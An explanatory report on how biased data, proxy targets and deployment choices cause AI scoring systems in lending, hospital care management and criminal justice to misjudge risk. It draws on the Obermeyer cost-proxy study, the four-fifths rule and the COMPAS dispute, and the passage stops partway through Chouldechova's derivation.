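# Misjudged risk in deployed AI systems: how biased data and design produce wrong outcomes, and how organisations assess them

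## How biased systems go wrong and how their risk is estimated

Banks, hospitals, courts, police forces, welfare offices and employers use AI systems to predict who will default on a loan, fall ill or reoffend, to match faces to photographs, and to rank job applicants. These systems make errors that often affect some groups more than others. An organisation that uses such a system forms some estimate of how much harm the errors will do and to whom, even if it is only a manager's sense that the tool is safe enough. Risk miscalibration is a gap between the harm the organisation expects and the harm the system causes, in total or to a particular group.

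Statisticians use the word calibration for a narrower property of the score itself. A score is calibrated if, among people given a score of 30%, about 30% turn out to have the predicted outcome. Either kind of miscalibration can occur without the other. Suppose a bank has a perfectly calibrated default score and assumes that its loan officers will review every refusal and catch most of the mistakes. The officers are busy and confirm nearly every refusal, so the bank badly underestimates the harm. A second bank has a score that overstates the probability of default among young borrowers by ten percentage points. It has measured the error, sends every young applicant with a bad score to a human underwriter, and has a fair idea of how many good applicants it still turns away. Its risk estimate is therefore sound even though its score is miscalibrated. To know its risk, a bank has to study its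 officers' decisions as well as its score.

### Where bias enters a loan model

In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2021) distinguish seven sources of harm by the stage of a system's life at which each enters. They object to the common explanation that a system fails because "the data is biased", since this treats a dataset as a finished object and hides the choices that produced it.

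The source of a bias determines the remedy, as two invented cases in their paper illustrate. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. The model improves after she retrains it with additional records of women who had heart attacks. A colleague's hiring model rates women as less suitable than men. He also collects more examples of women, but nothing changes because his model learns from human assessors' ratings, and the new ratings have the same bias as the old ones.

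An imaginary bank trains a loan model on twenty years of its own files. For half of those years, its officers turned down people from certain districts whatever their income. Families there bought fewer homes and built thinner credit histories, and the files record this correctly. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias, which arises even when the data are measured correctly. The American precedent is redlining, in which lenders refused mortgages by neighbourhood. Ferrara (2026) points out in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that a credit model that learns from such records can maximise overall profit and still deny loans to creditworthy minority applicants.

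The files also leave people out, which is called representation bias. The bank has repayment records only for people it lent to, so the sample omits everyone its officers refused. A small group fares badly even when the sampling is fair. Suppose the bank has 1,000 files and uses 600 to train the model, 100 to tune it and 300 to test it, the split in Suresh and Guttag's loan example. If recent immigrants are 5% of borrowers, there are about 30 in the training data and 15 in the test data. If one in five defaults, the test data contains three immigrant defaulters, and a single miss changes the measured error rate for those defaulters by 33 percentage points. The sample may also come from the wrong place. About 45% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard set of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Shankar and colleagues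 found in 2017 that a classifier trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on certain subjects, such as bridegrooms, when the pictures came from countries like Pakistan or India.

The bank wants to predict creditworthiness, but no file contains that. It needs a target, a recorded quantity for the model to predict, and chooses "missed a payment in the first year". This target is a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for one the bank cannot measure. Suppose one branch logs a payment as late the next morning, while another phones the customer first and often logs nothing. Customers of the stricter branch will look like worse risks than they are. Suresh and Guttag classify this as measurement bias and compare it to a factory site where closer monitoring turns up more mistakes, which then seem to justify even closer monitoring. Using arrests as a proxy for crime creates the same problem,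 because police watch some neighbourhoods more than others. More files of the same kind will not help the bank, just as more ratings did not help with the hiring model.

Next the bank fits one model to all borrowers, which can cause aggregation bias. Income that swings from month to month may be a sign of trouble for a salaried clerk but is normal for a farmer. If most borrowers are clerks, a model that gives these swings the same weight for everyone will suit the clerks and misjudge the farmers, or it may fit both groups poorly. Patton and colleagues found a real case in the Twitter posts of gang-involved young people in Chicago. Phrases that general-purpose language tools classified as aggressive were sometimes lyrics by a local rapper, and only people from the community recognised them.

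Training and testing are two further sources of bias. Training usually minimises average error, which rare cases barely affect. Hooker and colleagues showed that shrinking a model can widen the gap in performance between common and rare cases, because the smaller model keeps what it has learned about frequent features and loses the rest. Suresh and Guttag class this as learning bias. Testing can then miss these errors, a problem they call evaluation bias. Dark-skinned women make up 7.4% of the images in Adience and 4.4% of those in IJB-A, two common benchmarks for face analysis. A tool that was wrong about every dark-skinned woman in IJB-A and right about everyone else would score 95.6%.

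Once the model has given each applicant a probability of default, the bank must choose a threshold above which it refuses the loan. Suresh and Guttag treat this as a processing step and do not list it among their seven sources, but it can cause a good deal of harm. Suppose a default costs the bank £5,000 and a repaid loan earns it £500. Lending is profitable while the expected gain, (1 − p) × 500, exceeds the expected loss, p × 5,000, where p is the probability of default. The break-even point is p = 500/5,500, or about 9%. Among applicants at that threshold, the bank turns away ten who would have repaid for every defaulter it avoids. The calculation may be correct for the bank, but it leaves out the applicants' losses.

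Finally, organisations put the system into use, often for a purpose its builders did not intend. The bank's collections department may start using the score to decide which borrowers to pursue, or a sister company may use it to vet tenants. Suresh and Guttag call this deployment bias and give an example from criminal justice, where courts have used tools meant to predict reoffending to help set the length of sentences. They also include cases where a model that performs well on its own does harm because tired or deferential staff act on its output. They cite Stevenson's 2018 study of risk assessment in Kentucky, where evaluating the tools in isolation had produced unrealistic ideas of their benefits and consequences. This is a clear case of risk miscalibration that a more accurate score would not have fixed.

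### Two hundred applicants

To test its model, the bank scores 200 applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B, and then lends to all of them, including those the model flags as likely defaulters. This is necessary because the bank normally refuses the people it flags, so it never learns which of them would have repaid.

| What happened | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, defaulted | 15 | 30 | 45 |
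| Flagged, repaid | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Not flagged, defaulted | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Not flagged, repaid | 70 | 40 | 110 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

All the usual measures come from these counts. The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favourable result, which here means not being flagged and, in normal business, getting a loan.

| Measure | Meaning | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
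| Base rate | Share of the group that defaults | 20/100 = 20% | 40/100 = 40% |
| Selection rate | Share of the group not flagged | 75/100 = 75% | 50/100 = 50% |
| Impact ratio | Selection rate divided by that of the most selected group | 1 | 50/75 = 0.67 |
| False positive rate | Share of repayers whom the model flags | 10/80 = 12.5% | 20/60 = 33.3% |
| False negative rate | Share of defaulters whom the model fails to flag | 5/20 = 25% | 10/40 = 25% |
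| Precision | Share of flagged people who default | 15/25 = 60% | 30/50 = 60% |

Whether this model seems fair depends on which row of the table is compared. Its flags are correct equally often in both groups, and it misses the same share of defaulters in each. Yet an applicant from group B who would have repaid is 2.7 times as likely to be denied the loan as one from group A. Researchers have turned such comparisons into formal definitions of fairness. In Ferrara's summary, statistical parity requires equal selection rates, and equalized odds requires equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates (which amounts to equal false negative rates). The bank's model meets neither definition. When base rates differ, a useful score generally cannot satisfy every such definition at once. This conflict became famous through COMPAS, an American score for predicting reoffending.

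A model can be calibrated overall but not within each group, as the same counts show. If the model gives a score of 60% to everyone it flags and 12% to everyone else, it is calibrated across all 200 people, because 45 of the 75 flagged applicants (60%) defaulted, as did 15 of the other 125 (12%). But among unflagged applicants, the default rate is 6.7% in group A and 20% in group B, so the 12% score overstates the risk for A and understates it for B.

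The bank's estimate of harm can go wrong in a similar way. A risk analyst calculates that the model will deny loans to 30 of the 140 people who would repay, or 21%, and writes "about one in five" in the file. That is correct overall, but the rate is one in eight for group A and one in three for group B.

Readers of such numbers in a real audit have to check which result the auditor counts as "positive". Here a positive is a flag. Suresh and Guttag count a recommendation to lend as positive, so their false positive is a loan to somebody who does not repay it. The choice of favourable result also affects the impact ratio. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 94% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.96, which is close to equal, although the second group is refused three times as often.

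### The four-fifths rule

An impact ratio of 0.67 would worry an American employer because it falls below the four-fifths threshold in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Four federal agencies that help enforce employment discrimination law agreed on the Guidelines in 1978, after giving different advice on hiring tests. Under the version in force at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and a rate above four-fifths as no such evidence. The Guidelines deal with employment, but developers of many other kinds of system, such as those banks use for loans, also apply the rule.

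They also tend to misread the four-fifths rule. Raghavan and Kim (2024), a computer scientist and a law professor, explain in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the rule has never been a legal test of discrimination. The agencies meant it as a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to look at. Courts have generally declined to adopt it, and under their case law a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact (the legal term for a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately screens out a protected group). Even convincing statistics do not settle a case, because the employer may answer that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. The plaintiff may still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative.

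The 0.8 threshold became influential because staying above it saved employers money. If a test had no adverse impact, the employer did not have to validate it, which meant showing through a technical and costly study that it measured something relevant to the job. Under the Guidelines, the agencies also do not usually expect an employer to examine the individual parts of a hiring process if the process as a whole shows no adverse impact. An AI screening model with a ratio of 0.67 could therefore escape attention if later interviews happened to offset the disparity.

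The ratio's one large defect as a statistic is that it ignores the number of people in each group. Raghavan and Kim imagine two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.67. The first had 100 applicants of each sex and the second had ten. If the second firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have pointed to discrimination against men. They rightly call the disparity clearly more meaningful at the first firm, but even there the evidence is weak. A chi-squared test, one of the tests courts use, gives a probability of about 10% that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. The imaginary bank also has a ratio of 0.67 and 100 people in each group, but for its gap of 75% against 50% the probability is about 0.03%. With large groups, a gap can pass the rule even though chance would almost never produce it. If a lender approves 50% of 10,000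 applicants in one group and 45% of 10,000 in another, for example, the ratio is 0.9, which passes easily.

The Guidelines allow for this, at least on paper. Under the EEOC text, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small and the result is not significant. The agencies can also consider whether an employer discouraged some groups from applying or drew an unusual pool through special recruitment. Quoting only the 0.8 threshold leaves out these qualifications. Ferrara sees the consequences in audits, where fixed cut-offs raise false alarms about small groups defined by several traits at once, such as older women of one ethnicity, and miss real gaps in larger groups. He and his co-authors propose a test that adapts to the size of the group and marks out a "no-power zone",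 where there are too few people to reject the assumption that the system is fair. An organisation with fifteen immigrants in its test data would often fall in this zone.

Raghavan and Kim warn that the ratio can be gamed when developers use it as a goal while building a model. The bank, for example, could bring the ratio to 60/75, exactly 0.8, by approving ten more people from group B. If those ten are flagged applicants who go on to default, the bank meets the four-fifths rule without helping anyone the model wrongly flagged, and the false positive rate for group B stays at 33.3%.

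The rule's official standing weakened during 2026. In June the US Justice Department issued an opinion that the Guidelines' framework for disparate impact and validation conflicts with Title VII, the federal employment discrimination statute. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, the federal government's personnel office removed references to the Guidelines from its own rules as of 31 July, with limited practical effect on private employers. The EEOC planned to go further and rescind its interpretive portions of the Guidelines. The National Law Review reported a projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The proposal went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Organisations can still compute an impact ratio in the same way, whatever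 the agencies do.

### How organisations estimate the harm

The simplest estimate of risk multiplies how likely a harm is by how severe it would be. Suppose the bank estimates that a wrongly refused applicant borrows elsewhere at an extra cost of £300. With 30 wrongful refusals per 200 applications, it puts the harm at £9,000. But if people in group B can borrow only from payday lenders, at an extra cost of £900, the 10 wrongful refusals in group A cause £3,000 of harm and the 20 in group B cause £18,000. The bank's figure is then less than half the true total, even though it counted the errors correctly. Both likelihood and severity have to be estimated from evidence, which organisations get in four main ways.

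- In an impact assessment, staff set out in a structured form, usually before launch, what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. They can see a poor target or an unsuitable use at this stage, while it is still cheap to change. They cannot see error rates unless someone has measured them.
- A bias audit measures how results or errors differ between groups. With outputs and group membership alone, an auditor can compute selection rates and impact ratios; false positive and false negative rates also require knowing what happened to people afterwards. Raghavan and Kim point out that a firm testing a model during development has information that is no longer available when a court looks back at its effects.
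- A pilot runs the system on a small scale with real cases and real staff. It is a chance to watch whether loan officers overrule the score, and, if the bank lends to flagged applicants as well, to count the good borrowers among them.
- Monitoring after launch follows the system in ordinary use, through complaints, appeals, overrides and results by group. It can pick up uses nobody planned and changes in the population, which is why the governance framework in Ferrara's thesis includes continuous monitoring for such shifts. It cannot recover the repayment record of people the bank refused, so the false positives, the errors that hurt applicants most, largely stay out of sight.

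## A US hospital algorithm that used cost to stand for illness

American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals and insurers have to choose whom to enrol, and many rely on commercial prediction software to do it. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

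*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these tools at a large academic hospital. The researchers had the model's scores, inputs and target, along with the patients' later outcomes, which outside researchers rarely get. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. This gap existed even though the model predicted its target about equally well for both groups, because the target was the cost of care rather than illness.

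### How the score chose patients

The model used one year's insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical spending in the next. Its inputs were age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. If it was above the 55th, their primary care doctor received some background information and a prompt to consider enrolment.

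A hospital wants to know which patients would benefit most from the programme. That is hard to predict, since nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the extra care. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and the software uses cost in place of need.

Cost was a defensible choice, since sicker people generally use more care and one aim of the programmes is to save money. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer called cost an efficient summary of a person's needs, available in many datasets without any cleaning. The rest of the field used cost too. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten leading algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

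But total cost is a doubtful target even for saving money. According to the evidence Obermeyer and colleagues cite, the programmes mainly prevent the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays, would be closer to what the programmes can change.

### Two equally ill patients

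Ruth, who is White, and Diane, who is Black, are invented patients with the same four chronic conditions. Full treatment would cost $12,000 a year for each. Ruth gets all of it. Diane works shifts, has no car and misses some of her specialist appointments, so her insurer pays only $10,200. The $1,800 difference is close to the average of $1,801 a year that Obermeyer and colleagues found between Black and White patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

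The next year goes the same way. The model, whose inputs include last year's bills, predicts $12,000 for Ruth and $10,200 for Diane, and both predictions are exactly right. If the hospital enrols everyone with a predicted cost above $11,500, Ruth gets a nurse and Diane does not, although a care coordinator could help with missed appointments. If each further illness added $1,800 to Diane's bills, she would need a fifth condition for her score to match Ruth's.

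Leaving race out of the inputs does not prevent this, because patients' bills already reflect race. Predicting cost more accurately would not help either, since the predictions would reproduce the gap in spending more closely.

Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two broad causes. Poorer patients have more trouble getting to a doctor, because of distance, transport, work or child care. Race may also affect care directly, through discrimination, mistrust or poor communication. In one trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. Black patients also had lower costs than White patients for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

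### Accurate about cost, wrong about illness

The main sample consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients between 2013 and 2015, or about 100,000 patient-years. Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether the score was calibrated across race, first for cost and then for health. If R is the score and Y the outcome, the test is whether

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

which means that Black and White patients with the same score have the same outcome on average.

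Black and White patients with similar scores had similar costs over the following year. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were much sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where automatic selection began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

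A count of conditions is an imperfect measure of illness, since a patient usually has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. People who see doctors less may well be sicker than their records show. But laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier clinical research, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that these gaps imply differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30% respectively.

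Ordinary validation could not have caught this fault, because it compares predicted costs with actual costs. The model would have passed even if its developers had made that comparison separately for each race. Because both checks use cost as the correct answer, finding the fault required comparing the scores with a second outcome that the model was not trained to predict, such as diagnoses or blood tests.

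A check of selection rates would have been misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample's patient-years but 17.7% of those above the automatic cut, so their selection rate was about 1.6 times that of White patients. An auditor who applied the four-fifths rule would have found an impact ratio of 0.63, with White patients as the disadvantaged group. But Black patients in the sample were also much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2 for White patients, and they still received fewer places than their health called for.

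### What the figure of 46.5% means

The study's best-known result is that without the disparity, the Black share of automatically selected patients would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is not the effect of a new target, although Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, write that replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have produced the increase.

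Obermeyer and colleagues instead kept the original score and the number of places. They compared a White patient above the cutoff with a Black patient below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The swaps raised the number of places going to Black patients from 177 to 465 in every 1,000.

The swaps relied on patients' actual health in the year the score was meant to predict, which cannot be known in advance. The 46.5% therefore measures the size of the disparity, and a hospital should not expect better software to reach it.

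In a separate experiment in the same paper, Obermeyer and colleagues studied the effect of changing the target. They trained three models on two thirds of the hospital's data, without race, and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in the target. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
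|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share, from 14.1% to 26.7%. (The 14.1% differs from the vendor's 17.7% because the vendor trained its model on national data.) The model trained on chronic conditions captured less of the total spending, but almost as much of the avoidable spending and considerably more of the illness. A developer who looked only at predictive performance could have defended any of the three targets and had little reason to suspect how much the choice mattered to Black patients.

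### The vendor's response

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the work on its own national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training process. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, an 84% reduction.

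So the company could confirm the problem with data it already held, and a first correction required changing only what the algorithm was trained to predict. The study doesn't describe any earlier estimate by the vendor or the hospital of the harm the score might do.

The researchers' paper did not name the product, but New York's financial and health regulators identified it as Impact Pro in a letter to UnitedHealth Group on 25 October 2019, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. They called on the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or to stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had validated its cost model as "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That was true, but it did not address the criticism that the algorithm used cost to stand for illness.

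Optum, the UnitedHealth business that developed the software, had a better argument. In a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, it called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" and said the cost model was only one of many elements in choosing patients, the most important being the doctor's expertise.

Obermeyer and colleagues' data on doctors' decisions give no evidence that doctors corrected the score's bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had filled the same places at random from among patients with similar scores. The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but they report a p-value of 0.83 for the difference. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band of scores would have raised the Black share to 26.9%, so anyone who relied on doctors to make the score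 safe was underestimating the risk.

### When more data makes a prediction worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that giving a model more inputs can make it worse when the target it is trained to predict is biased. Developers often add inputs to try to improve a model, an attitude that Julian Nyarko, a law professor at Stanford, summed up as "It can't hurt, right?" in Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in 'Kitchen Sink' Approaches to Data* (2024).

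To illustrate, suppose a model has only Ruth's and Diane's diagnoses, which are identical. Its best prediction for both is their average bill, $11,100. A second model that also has last year's bills can predict each woman's cost exactly. The next table gives both models' mean squared error, first against what the insurer pays and then against the $12,000 of care each woman needs.

| Inputs | Prediction for Ruth | Prediction for Diane | Error against cost | Error against need |
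|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | $11,100 | $11,100 | 810,000 | 810,000 |
| Diagnoses and past bills | $12,000 | $10,200 | 0 | 1,620,000 |

The extra input removes all the error in predicting cost but doubles the error in predicting need. It also puts Ruth ahead of Diane in the queue, whereas the simpler model ranked them equally.

The general result explains when this happens. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the existing inputs and Z the new one. Let f be the best prediction of Y′ from X and Z together. Adding Z changes the mean squared error on the true outcome by

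E[Var(f | X)] − 2 E[Cov(f, Y | X)].

The first term is the variance that the new input creates in the predictions for people who otherwise look the same. The second is twice the covariance between those predictions and the true outcome. If the proxy is the true outcome, the covariance equals the variance and the total cannot be positive, so adding an input never makes an ideal model worse. The same holds if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise. In the example, past bills make the predictions differ, but the women's needs are equal, so the covariance is zero and the error rises by the full 810,000.

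Zanger-Tishler and colleagues conclude from this that developers should leave out an input if its correlations with the proxy and with the true outcome have opposite signs among people who are alike on the other inputs. They argue that a person's neighbourhood may meet this condition when arrest is used as a proxy for crime.

They also tested the idea on health data, using a synthetic version of the hospital records that Obermeyer's team had released. Both of their models predicted future cost. The larger had 150 inputs, including past spending, age, sex and race, while the smaller had 128, all describing current health. For each model, the researchers counted how many of the selected patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more of these high-need patients and more Black patients.

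The experiment does not isolate the effect of past spending, because the larger model also used race, which the commercial product did not. The rule is also hard to apply, since a developer who uses a proxy usually cannot measure the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring it for a small group of people. Even a sample too small to train a model may show which inputs to drop.

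### Whether hospitals and insurers now check their targets

There are tools for checking whether a model's target is biased. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022), written for models that predict hospital readmission, includes a question about whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. The STANDING Together recommendations, published in 2024 as *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, call on those who document health datasets to point out labels at high risk of bias, including proxies. The developers of AEquity, a statistical method, tested it on the health-cost data in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025). With a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data, it identified total cost as a biased target and chronic conditions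 as a better one. AEquity can only compare outcomes that have already been recorded.

There is much less evidence that organisations use such checks. Michael Humphreys, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, reported on a survey of 93 health insurers by sixteen states in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025). Of these insurers, 63 said they test the outcomes of their algorithms for bias and 21 said they do not. The techniques they named include disparate impact, equalized odds, sensitivity, specificity and predictive value. These compare selection rates between groups, or compare predictions with the recorded target. None would reveal that the target was a poor measure of need. For modelling data, 59 insurers said they test for bias and 25 said they do not. These tests could in principle cover the target, but the summary does not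 break them down.

Researchers at the University of Minnesota analysed 2,425 responses to a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. In the 2024 survey, 57% of hospitals with such models said they had checked all or most of them for bias. The questionnaire's example of a bias check was whether false positive rates are equal across races, which again assumes that the model is predicting the right thing. Hospitals may also evaluate models like the one Obermeyer studied less often than others. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, hospitals were less likely to evaluate models for outpatient follow-up than those for clinical care.

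These surveys did not include a question about whether organisations had ever compared a score with an outcome other than its target, so they don't show how many have. An insurer could truthfully answer yes to every question about bias testing and still use cost as a proxy for illness. Ragnedda and Ruiu, who describe the original model as "competently predicting the wrong thing", want auditors to identify each proxy and explain why it represents the intended goal.

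It is also unclear how far the original product was corrected. The 84% reduction came from a trial on the manufacturer's data, and when the study appeared, the researchers only hoped to include the improvements in a future version. They also did not test whether patients chosen by a health-based score gain more from the programme than those chosen by cost. Chronic illness is a better measure of need than spending, but it remains an assumption that the neediest patients benefit most.

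## COMPAS, a calibrated score with unequal errors

American courts, jails and probation offices use COMPAS, a commercial scoring system, to estimate how likely the police are to arrest a person again. Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed the system, whose name stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants in one Florida county as high risk almost twice as often as White ones. Northpointe replied that flagged defendants in both groups were about equally likely to be arrested again. Both claims were numerically correct, and the arithmetic that makes them compatible applies to any system that sorts people into risky and safe.

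### What the score means and how Broward County used it

COMPAS uses 137 questions on topics such as criminal history, social environment and attitudes, according to *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026). Staff take some answers from official records and get the rest from interviews and questionnaires. The software ranks each person against a reference population and gives scores from 1 to 10, so an 8 does not mean an 80% chance. Scores of 1 to 4 usually count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Northpointe has published which variables enter each scale but keeps their weights secret.

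COMPAS scores are ranks, so researchers test their calibration as in the hospital study, by checking whether Black and White people with the same score are rearrested at the same rate.

Hundreds of jurisdictions use COMPAS, according to Severson. At the time of the *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Needs Assessment Study*, all 57 probation departments outside New York City had it. It informs sentencing in Wisconsin, although Loudermilk Bhatia (2024) found in *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism* that judges there depart from its risk levels.

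The sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, adopted COMPAS in May 2008. Its pretrial staff interviewed people in the main jail for about twenty minutes and gave the court their scores to help it decide whom to release before trial. The office required released people with a combined score of 1 to 5 to report in person every other month, and it recommended electronic monitoring for scores of 8 to 10.

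### The sheriff's validation report

Two years after adopting the tool, the sheriff's office had a validation report from Florida State University. Broward used COMPAS to predict arrests or missed court dates before trial, but Blomberg, Bales and colleagues (2010) noted in *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* that there appeared to be no published evidence that it could do so. They followed 5,575 people released from the jail in 2009. The table gives the share at each risk level who were arrested again within twelve months.

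| Risk level | White | Black | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18.8% | 18.2% | 19.5% | 11.2% |
| Medium | 38.7% | 38.9% | 42.2% | 19.6% |
| High | 58.5% | 62.7% | 62.1% | 51.3% |

Blomberg and colleagues found no significant differences by race, and the first two columns are consistent with this. The columns for men and women differ considerably. A medium-risk woman was no more likely to be arrested again than a low-risk man, so the score overstated women's risk. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward did not use it in 2010 and still was not when ProPublica examined the county's scores several years later.

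The report contains no false positive rates. A reader can calculate one for the whole sample from the published counts. About 525 of the 1,772 people with no new arrest in the year, or 30%, had a medium or high score. The table by race gives only percentages, not the number of people at each score level, so a reader cannot do the same calculation for Black and White defendants separately. The sheriff's office therefore had evidence that the scores meant the same thing for both races, but no figures comparing their error rates.

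Other assessments of the time had a similar gap. The vendor's own study, *Evaluating the Predictive Validity of the Compas Risk and Needs Assessment System* (Brennan, Dieterich and Ehret, 2009), reported generally acceptable accuracy. It compared the races by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. The AUC was 69% for White people and 67% for Black people. AUC measures how well a score ranks people within a group, so two groups can have the same AUC and very different false positive rates.

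### ProPublica's count and Northpointe's reply

ProPublica detailed the method behind *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The journalists obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014 and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people to court records by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

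ProPublica followed Northpointe's guide for practitioners in looking for a new offence within two years, which it measured by arrest. It counted a medium or high score as a flag. It calculated the error rates on a sample of 7,214 people, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants.

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
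| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 1,901/3,696 = 51.4% | 966/2,454 = 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 805/1,795 = 44.8% | 349/1,488 = 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 532/1,901 = 28.0% | 461/966 = 47.7% |
| Precision | 1,369/2,174 = 63.0% | 505/854 = 59.1% |

ProPublica based its case on two error rates. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants as higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants as low risk.

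In its reply, Northpointe relied on the last row, arguing that the right test was whether flagged people reoffend at the same rate in each group, and showed that COMPAS passed. Academic critics of ProPublica tested calibration and found that COMPAS passed that too. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked both claims on the 6,150 Black and White defendants and agreed. If anything, the flags slightly understated the risk of Black defendants, since 63% of flagged Black defendants had a new arrest, compared with 59% of flagged White defendants.

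The gap in false positive rates remains at a higher threshold. ProPublica counted medium scores as flags, which some critics said set the threshold too low. When only high scores count, the false positive rates are 16% for Black defendants and 5% for White ones, a larger ratio than at ProPublica's threshold. Differences in criminal record do not fully explain the gap either. Chouldechova found that, among people who did not reoffend, a Black defendant's odds of a flag were 2.6 times a White defendant's, and still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

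*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a more serious problem with the data. Among people with less than two years of follow-up, the journalists had kept those with a new arrest but dropped those without one. This inflated the overall rearrest rate from about 36% to 45%, so the base rates and precision in the table are too high. Correcting the error hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, because each is a share of people with the same outcome. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds.

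### Why both sets of numbers hold

Chouldechova connected the two sides with an identity that follows from the error table. Take a group of N people, of whom a share p reoffend. The tool catches all of these pN people except the false negatives, which gives pN × (1 − false negative rate) correct flags. For every correct flag there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

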